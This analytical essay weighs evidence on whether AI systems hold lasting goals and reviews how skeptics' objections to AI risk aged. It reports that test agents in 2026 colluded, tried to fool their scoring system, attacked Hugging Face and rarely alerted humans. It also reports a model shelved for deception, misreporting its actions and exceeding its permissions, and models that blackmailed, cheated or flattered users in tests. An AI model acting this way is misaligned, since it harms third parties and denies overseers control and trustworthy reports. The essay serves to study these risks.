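Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers. They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, to allow for some inconsistency:

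P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread, the model chooses *x* 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

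Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which resembles Omohundro's chess robot guarding its goal. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by force.

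Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that such answers reveal stable values. They gave five leading models survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. They then retested GPT-4o on the value of lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that offered it.

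GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because it was nearly indifferent, in which case forcing it to choose turned very weak preferences into a ranking. Or developers may have trained it to give the tactful answer when one is available, in which case its preferences could still affect its decisions. Both kinds of questionnaire record only the model's answers, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

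*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) therefore tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The researchers first repeated the earlier procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving lives in a certain country. Each pair of entries included one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models judged 8,400 pairs without knowing which entry was for the preferred outcome.

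| What differed between the two entries | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models' consistent rankings of outcomes therefore did not predict what they would work for.

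The experiment is weakened by its imaginary sponsor, since a model may have treated the prize as irrelevant. But the last row suggests that the prize could matter, because models did worse work when success would pay for something harmful. Developers had probably trained them to avoid such harms. This aversion affected several kinds of writing, so it is the closest thing in the study to a goal that carries across tasks, and developers want models to have it. The experiment also didn't test the strongest models available, so it can't show that more capable models would ignore their preferences too.

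A model's preferences may change from job to job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that placing a model in a different deployment context changed its ranking of countries. An agent whose preferences depend on its current job would be poorly suited to pursuing a plan that spans many jobs.

### Systematic errors and random ones

Hägele and colleagues looked for goals in models' mistakes. If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should point the same way each time. If it was merely erratic, they should scatter. A standard formula separates the two:

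error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers the question many times:

| Answers, each equally common | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
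|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 or 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, each model answered every question at least 30 times. Mistakes became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, a model's mistakes were more incoherent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although it was right about as often.

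Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right direction faster than they learned to follow it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

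That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If a better model cuts bias² from 50 to 4 and variance from 50 to 16, its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The tasks also had agreed right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training targets for these tasks were badly wrong. They worry that where developers accidentally reward the wrong thing, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

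Random errors are also easier to correct. Averaging several independent answers reduces the variance but does not change the bias. For the model that answers 10 or 14, averaging four answers at a time would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. As the researchers point out, an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. It can still check its work or have another agent check it, but such checks would not remove systematic error.

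### How well agents keep to an assigned goal

The opposite worry is that agents don't pursue their assigned goals enough. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a given goal. A model that can do each part of a task separately but doesn't use those abilities in the full task would score low, however capable it is. Most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

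Agents can also lose track of a goal. Arike and colleagues studied this "goal drift" in *Technical Report* (2025) by putting agents in charge of simulated stock trading and giving them competing objectives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could stick to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words), but every agent drifted to some extent. They drifted more by failing to sell shares that no longer fitted the goal than by buying the wrong ones.

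Newer agents are better at sticking to their goals, but they can still copy an agent that has abandoned its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models kept to this even under pressure to do something else. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from this goal, they often carried on in the same direction.

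### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents. The main model behind the incident that followed was an internal model OpenAI calls "highly persistent". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened, based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

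OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. A mistake in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it. Within hours they had worked out the answers the test asked for. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had got those answers, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

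METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to inspect the results closely. Many agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at such tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
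| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

This could be evidence of lasting goals, of pursuing an assigned task too far, or of imitation. The table fits the second explanation best, because nearly every agent's reasoning was ultimately about passing the test. METR also found that attempts to tamper with records were almost always aimed at the automatic scorer or security checks, and rarely at people. An AI planning for the long term would have more reason to worry about what people would find.

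Imitation probably explains why so many joined. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents that inherited another agent's drift behaved in much the same way. Imitation could also have begun in pretraining, since models have read many stories about machines that band together. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report can't confirm this or rule it out.

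The best evidence for something more lasting is that agents helped each other even when this put them at a disadvantage. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help others cheat. An agent interested only in its own score wouldn't usually do that, although several had already concluded that their chances were close to zero. METR also mentions OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A tendency that appears in many separate runs comes from the model and not just from one set of instructions. But a tendency to cooperate with other agents is very different from a goal such as controlling the world, and METR didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

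The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why they acted, because a model can leave things out of it. METR relied on AI agents to read most of this reasoning, and those agents were often unreliable.

### The price of persistence

Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation.

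Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when work gets hard. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within bounds. In 2025 researchers were measuring how far models fell short of using their full abilities, but by late 2026 OpenAI was holding back a model partly because it didn't stop where it should.

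OpenAI hasn't published how often these failures occurred, but the earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar tendency in outside tests. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains.

All of this is consistent with agents that pursue their tasks too hard. Inaccurate reports could have the same cause, if training rewarded models for appearing to have finished. But a model with hidden long-term goals might also exceed its authority and misreport its actions, so the Astra tests, as OpenAI has described them, don't distinguish between these two explanations.

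### Harm without lasting goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm in a few days, and their behavior, as METR describes it, can be explained without goals that lasted beyond their tests. They sought login details and access to more computers because those might help with the task, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's prediction that agents would protect themselves fits less well, since some knowingly risked ending their own runs.

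Nor does such harm require most agents to misbehave at first. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of starting something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20,000 agents and a chance of 1 in 5,000 each, the chance that at least one does this is about 98 per cent. The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and one agent started the main message board. Others could then copy what it did. Copying can turn one agent's random error into something hundreds of agents do together, which makes Hägele and colleagues' findings less reassuring. The agents also checked each other's results and corrected some false theories, and this kind of error correction makes a group more coherent than its members.

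The group's project also outlasted many of its agents. Some passed on what they knew as their runs ended, and new agents continued the work. A goal can therefore persist in shared notes even if no individual agent keeps it, much as a company's plans survive changes of staff.

The results partly support Karnofsky and Etzioni's early doubt. The most capable systems companies now build choose their own intermediate steps, including forbidden ones, so they don't fit Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool or Etzioni's comparison of it to a calculator. But it is still reasonable to doubt that AI would have lasting purposes of its own. Consistent answers on a questionnaire didn't make models work harder, and the July agents mostly seem to have been trying to pass a test.

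The safety this provides depends on the tasks people assign. An agent whose job ends on Friday may have no use for lasting control. But someone could tell an agent to maximise a fund's profits indefinitely, and give it the memory to continue from one run to the next. That agent would have a lasting goal, even though the goal came entirely from its instructions. Today's agents might drift from such a goal over months or years, but developers are trying to make them more reliable over long periods.

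Researchers could test for stable goals more directly by giving the same model many unrelated jobs, each with a chance to divert some money or computing power towards an outcome nobody had mentioned. If the model kept choosing the same outcome, even when that made it do the job worse, this would be much stronger evidence of a goal of its own than a single attack in one test.

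## Why these objections aged better

Doubts about whether AI would have lasting goals, and about laboratories, robots and factories, have held up better than most claims that capable AI was impossible or centuries away. Perhaps the doubts came from better thinkers. One way to check is to compare different claims by the same critic, which holds the critic's general judgement constant.

### The same critics, right and wrong

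In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Davis accepted that society might want rules to halt AI research "far short of human intelligence". He added that, fortunately, such rules wouldn't need to affect anyone's research "any time in the foreseeable future". A rule like that would almost certainly stop work at the leading AI companies today. Davis gave no date, so a defender could say that nobody in 2014 could foresee 2026. On that reading, though, readers couldn't use the remark to judge when to start worrying.

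Two pages earlier, Davis had doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power, and nobody has refuted that.

He was also half right about AI and ethics. He thought that understanding morality as people do would be one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested listing admirable dead people and forbidding an AI to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their opinions. Current chatbots can make a good guess at what such people would have disapproved of. But Davis also saw little reason why an AI that understood morality would be hard to make moral. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet most of them carried on.

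Kevin Kelly's record is mixed too. His argument that thinking can't replace experiments has weakened but still holds. In a later post on The Technium, *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he argued that AI wasn't improving exponentially. The AI researchers he asked could point to exponential growth in processors and data but not in intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure. He concluded that people had decades to correct the machines' mistakes.

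METR has since measured exponential growth in one kind of ability. Kelly may have been right about the AI of his day, but his inference that we had decades looks poor. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. That is no longer true, though companies still roughly follow his remedy of changing the algorithm when people dislike the results.

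### Lee's five reasons

Timothy B. Lee's August 2014 article, which Electronic Design summarises, is a useful sample because he chose his five reasons before anyone knew which would last.

| Lee's reason | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most of the information needed to solve hard problems isn't written down | Weakened but standing |
| Machines depend on people for energy, materials and repairs | Upheld so far |
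| Scientists won't be able to emulate a human brain accurately | Not tested, and no longer important |
| Gaining power takes relationships more than intelligence | Weakened but standing |
| When intelligence is abundant, land, energy and minerals will be worth more | Not yet tested |

To illustrate unwritten information, Lee imagined a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese. He thought this person would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers. Language models have since become fluent in Chinese mostly by reading, though developers also train them on people's ratings, which gives them some indirect contact with speakers. The example failed because a large enough collection of text turned out to contain most of what a learner needs. Lee's general point could still hold, since the right settings for a machine in a chip plant may not be in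 any text.

Lee argued that in brain emulation, small errors in the model of each neuron would compound, as they do in weather forecasts. He may well have been right. But machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, and AI companies never needed to copy a brain. A correct objection can stop mattering when engineers find another route, and the same could happen to objections that rely on the difficulty of building robot hands.

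Lee supported his point about relationships by noting that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies don't run societies. He thought any plausible takeover would need thousands of people to cooperate, and saw no reason a computer would recruit them better than a human scientist. Experiments have since provided a reason. AI has been more persuasive than professional canvassers in text, though only on small requests.

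His point about scarce resources is not very reassuring even if it is true. If land, energy and minerals become the most valuable things in the world, an AI with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to want them, as Omohundro argued.

### Constantin's change of mind

In April 2023, Sarah Constantin published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer". According to *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a short forum summary, she expected general AI that could act as an agent to be more than ten years away. She questioned whether the methods of the time would give machines good models of the world, an understanding of cause and effect, or goals that stayed the same even as their picture of the world changed.

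One reader commenting under *[Link] Sarah Constantin* thought Constantin had defended the wrong position. She had conceded that aligning AI, or getting it to want what people want, was hard, and had relied on the danger being distant. The reader said that anyone who believed both should still be very worried.

A year later Constantin withdrew her main argument. She had doubted that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. Now she thought the safe bet was that the industry would eventually create real minds, "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

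She still thought that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, so a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She also still thought that humans and other mammals have a special capacity for seeking goals, which might include awareness of their own existence. She thought an AI would need this capacity before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources, and she saw no sign of it in the models of 2024.

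The claim about nanotechnology has not failed. The claim about agency is harder to judge, because she admitted that she didn't fully understand what the special capacity was. The July 2026 agents tried to get login details and more computers, but some of them sacrificed their own runs, and the word "robustly" is open to interpretation.

Constantin publicly gave up a central belief but still found these two objections convincing, so stubbornness is a poor explanation for why she kept them. This doesn't show that the objections are true, because she may have kept them for lack of any evidence that could have changed her mind.

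### Results that could not refute them

Many bottleneck objections grant that AI will become very capable. Kelly, for example, asked what would happen the day after a machine smarter than people appeared. A new model that was better at mathematics brought the world closer to the situation he had already assumed, so it gave him no reason to change his mind.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

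P(claim, given the result) = *c* × *t* / (*c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

Here *c* is the probability of the claim before the result, *t* is the probability of the result if the claim is true, and *f* is the probability of the result if the claim is false.

Suppose someone in 2014 thought it 50 per cent likely that AI good at research-level mathematics was at least fifty years away, and also 50 per cent likely that even a superintelligence would need decades of experiments to build molecular machines. Then a model gets nearly full marks on a research-level mathematics test. The probabilities in this table are all invented.

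| Claim | Before | Chance of the result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is fifty years away | 50% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Molecular machines need decades of experiments | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

(The first chance isn't zero because the test might be flawed or the answers might have leaked.)

The claim about experiments ends up over twelve times as probable as the claim about mathematics, though its own probability has not risen. Someone who noticed in 2026 that one skeptic had been refuted and the other hadn't might easily credit the second with foresight.

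This is probably the most important reason the objections lasted, because it applies to Davis's objection about power and Kelly's about experiments, as well as to many doubts about goals. It applies less to Lee's claim about dependence, because companies could have automated a whole industry by now without building a superintelligence, but haven't.

Indirect evidence can still change the probability that a bottleneck objection is true, but only slowly. For example, an automated laboratory might get a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the objection is true and 0.5 if it is false. One such result would lower the objection's probability from 50 to 44 per cent, and ten independent ones would lower it to about 10 per cent. But results from several laboratories aren't independent if they all chose experiments that happen to be quick.

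### A bottleneck that was real

Some of the objections lasted because they were right. The best example outside the economics of research comes from the debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve itself suddenly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches some 700 pages that the two produced between 2008 and 2013 for predictions that later events could settle. For each one, it assesses whose view would have left a believer less surprised.

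Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than better hardware. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. If so, an AI in somebody's basement might become superhuman overnight by rewriting its own software. Hanson expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from huge amounts of knowledge and computing power. In his view, the AI in the basement would have to buy, rent or steal more computers, which would take time and might attract attention.

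Events favoured Hanson's view. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, and most of the big advances depended on that growth. Anyone who thought a 1996 desktop was powerful enough for advanced AI would have been very surprised.

Not everybody accepts this score. One reader, commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, suggested that researchers in 2008 might have invented today's methods if they had been given today's chips, but would probably have got quite far on their existing computers if they had been given the key papers instead. Nobody can run that experiment, so algorithms may have mattered more than this score allows for. That would still not make the desktop estimate correct. Another reader noted that models small enough to run on an ordinary computer were much worse than the best ones and couldn't be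 trained on one.

Computing power was a real limit, and AI companies dealt with it by spending enormous sums on chips. So even an objection that correctly identifies a bottleneck may only predict what people will have to pay for.

### Bottleneck claims that failed

Other claims about bottlenecks did badly. Hanson himself admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, so people would have to supply knowledge until machines could read and learn for themselves. Hanson thought this view reasonable, but it failed a fair test when language models later learned from ordinary text without Cyc's help.

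Constantin wrongly expected that nobody would put serious resources into industrial robots that learn, and has said she felt "a little silly" about it. Her reasons were sensible. Training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot full of costly chips couldn't compete on price with one that followed a fixed program. Even conventional robots were common only in car and electronics factories. But then the humanoid company Figure raised $675 million, and Skild, which develops general-purpose AI for robots, reportedly raised close to $300 million.

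She had assumed that AI would stall because people were lazy or cliquish, as she had seen happen with many valuable technologies. But when there is a huge reward for building the most powerful technology, it doesn't matter if most people are lazy, because the money will go to those who aren't. She concluded that people will eventually do anything lucrative enough, however hard, expensive or weird, unless somebody prohibits it by force.

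That lesson could weaken several of the surviving objections, since there is also a great deal of money in automating chip plants. But investment shows only that people are trying. For example, the money spent so far doesn't contradict Brooks's pessimistic forecast for humanoids.

In a 2023 discussion on Understanding AI, one participant argued that text written by AI could help a model absorb what was already in its training data, but that in "most domains" only interaction with the external world could produce new knowledge. This claim has also become less convincing. Mathematics is an exception, because a model can learn from proofs that a computer has checked. The exception doesn't refute a claim about most domains, but it includes some of the subjects in which AI has improved most.

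The claims in this group that failed were mostly about things companies could buy or collect, such as investment and text, while the objections that survive are mostly about things that take time or physical skill. These remaining obstacles may really be harder to overcome. Companies may also have removed the easier ones first and only just started on the rest.

### Claims with no number attached

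Davis complained that Bostrom gave neither a date nor a probability for superintelligence. He was right, but he put no number on his own doubt about power, and Kelly put none on his argument about experiments. In the same *Yudkowsky vs Hanson* discussion, a reader gives a good warning about such claims, distinguishing the skill of forecasters from that of astrologers, who write things that people will later read as correct. The reader suggests that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still disagree, after its date has passed, about whether it came true.

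Some critics have since made predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as Lee's forecast for self-sufficient AI and Constantin's bet about drug testing. Neither has been proven wrong so far, but there has not been much time for that to happen.

Some objectors also now make weaker claims. Lee's 2014 article gave reasons why machines wouldn't rule the world. His later forecast implies an 80 to 90 per cent chance that AI will eventually be able to survive without us, though he still doubts that it would take over. A prediction that something will take fifty years shouldn't reassure us as much as a prediction that it won't happen.

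In the 2023 discussion, one participant argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it, if only because a supplier might send a part that didn't match its specifications. A reader answered that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time without first seeing prototypes collapse. More importantly, the reader said, a dangerous AI could still need some tests, as long as it needed few enough to outmanoeuvre people. Some tests will very likely always be necessary, but this protects people only if the number of tests is large.

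### What people choose to measure

Researchers can test a new model on mathematics quickly and cheaply, but to test a robot in a hundred kitchens they need the hardware and access to the kitchens. Most well-known benchmarks therefore measure work done on a computer, and researchers have done less to test doubts about whether AI can do physical work.

Kelly's claim about exponential progress was difficult to dispute while there was no agreed scale for AI's abilities, and it became much harder to defend once METR built one. Something similar but smaller happened with Holson's list of household chores, most of which a robot completed within months. Other doubts about robots might be refuted just as quickly if somebody turned them into tests.

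But measurement doesn't explain every case. Driverless cars are easy to count, yet skeptics were right to expect that they would take many years to become a working taxi service.

Hindsight also makes the objections look better than they were. Suppose critics made 50 false claims in 2014, and each had a one in five chance of escaping refutation until now. About ten would remain, and anyone who collected those ten would think the critics had been remarkably perceptive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduces this problem by considering only one collection of writings. The same method gives a fairly good result for Lee's article, since none of his five reasons has clearly failed. But only his doubt about brain emulation concerned whether anyone could build a very capable AI. If a critic mostly raises bottlenecks, most of the objections will survive, for the reason Bayes' rule makes clear.

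### Untested claims about the danger

People who warn about AI have also made untested claims and failed ones. Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about Cyc and in expecting AI to arrive before brain emulation, but less accurate about computing power and about whether improvements to one AI system would help with others. He expected them not to transfer because every project used a different design. Most of the field then adopted the same kind of neural network, and ideas spread easily. That made it less likely that one project would suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

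*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grew out of an impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. These mistakes are a reason not to simply trust his confidence, but they don't refute his argument that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals. Similarly, Davis was wrong about timing, but that doesn't refute his doubt about power.

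Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no way to test the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that current training methods will produce AIs with alien goals. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems. They have a stake in the matter, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and were answering people who say their work will destroy the world. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the same book, reaches the milder verdict stated in its title.

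Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. But Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that a weak AI would behave well whether its goals were good or bad. If good behaviour is equally likely either way, then by Bayes' rule a chatbot's good behaviour is no evidence for or against alien goals. Everyday experience therefore doesn't count against Bostrom's warning, just as mathematics benchmarks don't count against Kelly's argument.

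Skeptics of AI risk reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. This is sensible because countless people have eaten office cookies without harm. No one has comparable experience with superintelligences, so the two sides are arguing about what to believe before there is evidence.

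Yudkowsky and Soares cite some evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered their users. They say a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the behaviour looks human. Because the misconduct fits both theories, it doesn't favour either one. A better test would be behaviour that one theory predicts and the other makes unlikely, such as a model repeatedly sacrificing its assigned task for something no person would want.

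Barnett and colleagues' own view was easier to prove wrong. They wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had become dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them. They expected this method to keep working, since AIs would pass through a long period in which they could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra then proved more deceptive than its predecessor. Control did not improve as smoothly as their account suggested, but OpenAI noticed the faults in Astra and held it back, which is the method Barnett and colleagues recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method will fail once an AI is strong enough to win if it turns against us, and no one can test that claim on existing systems.
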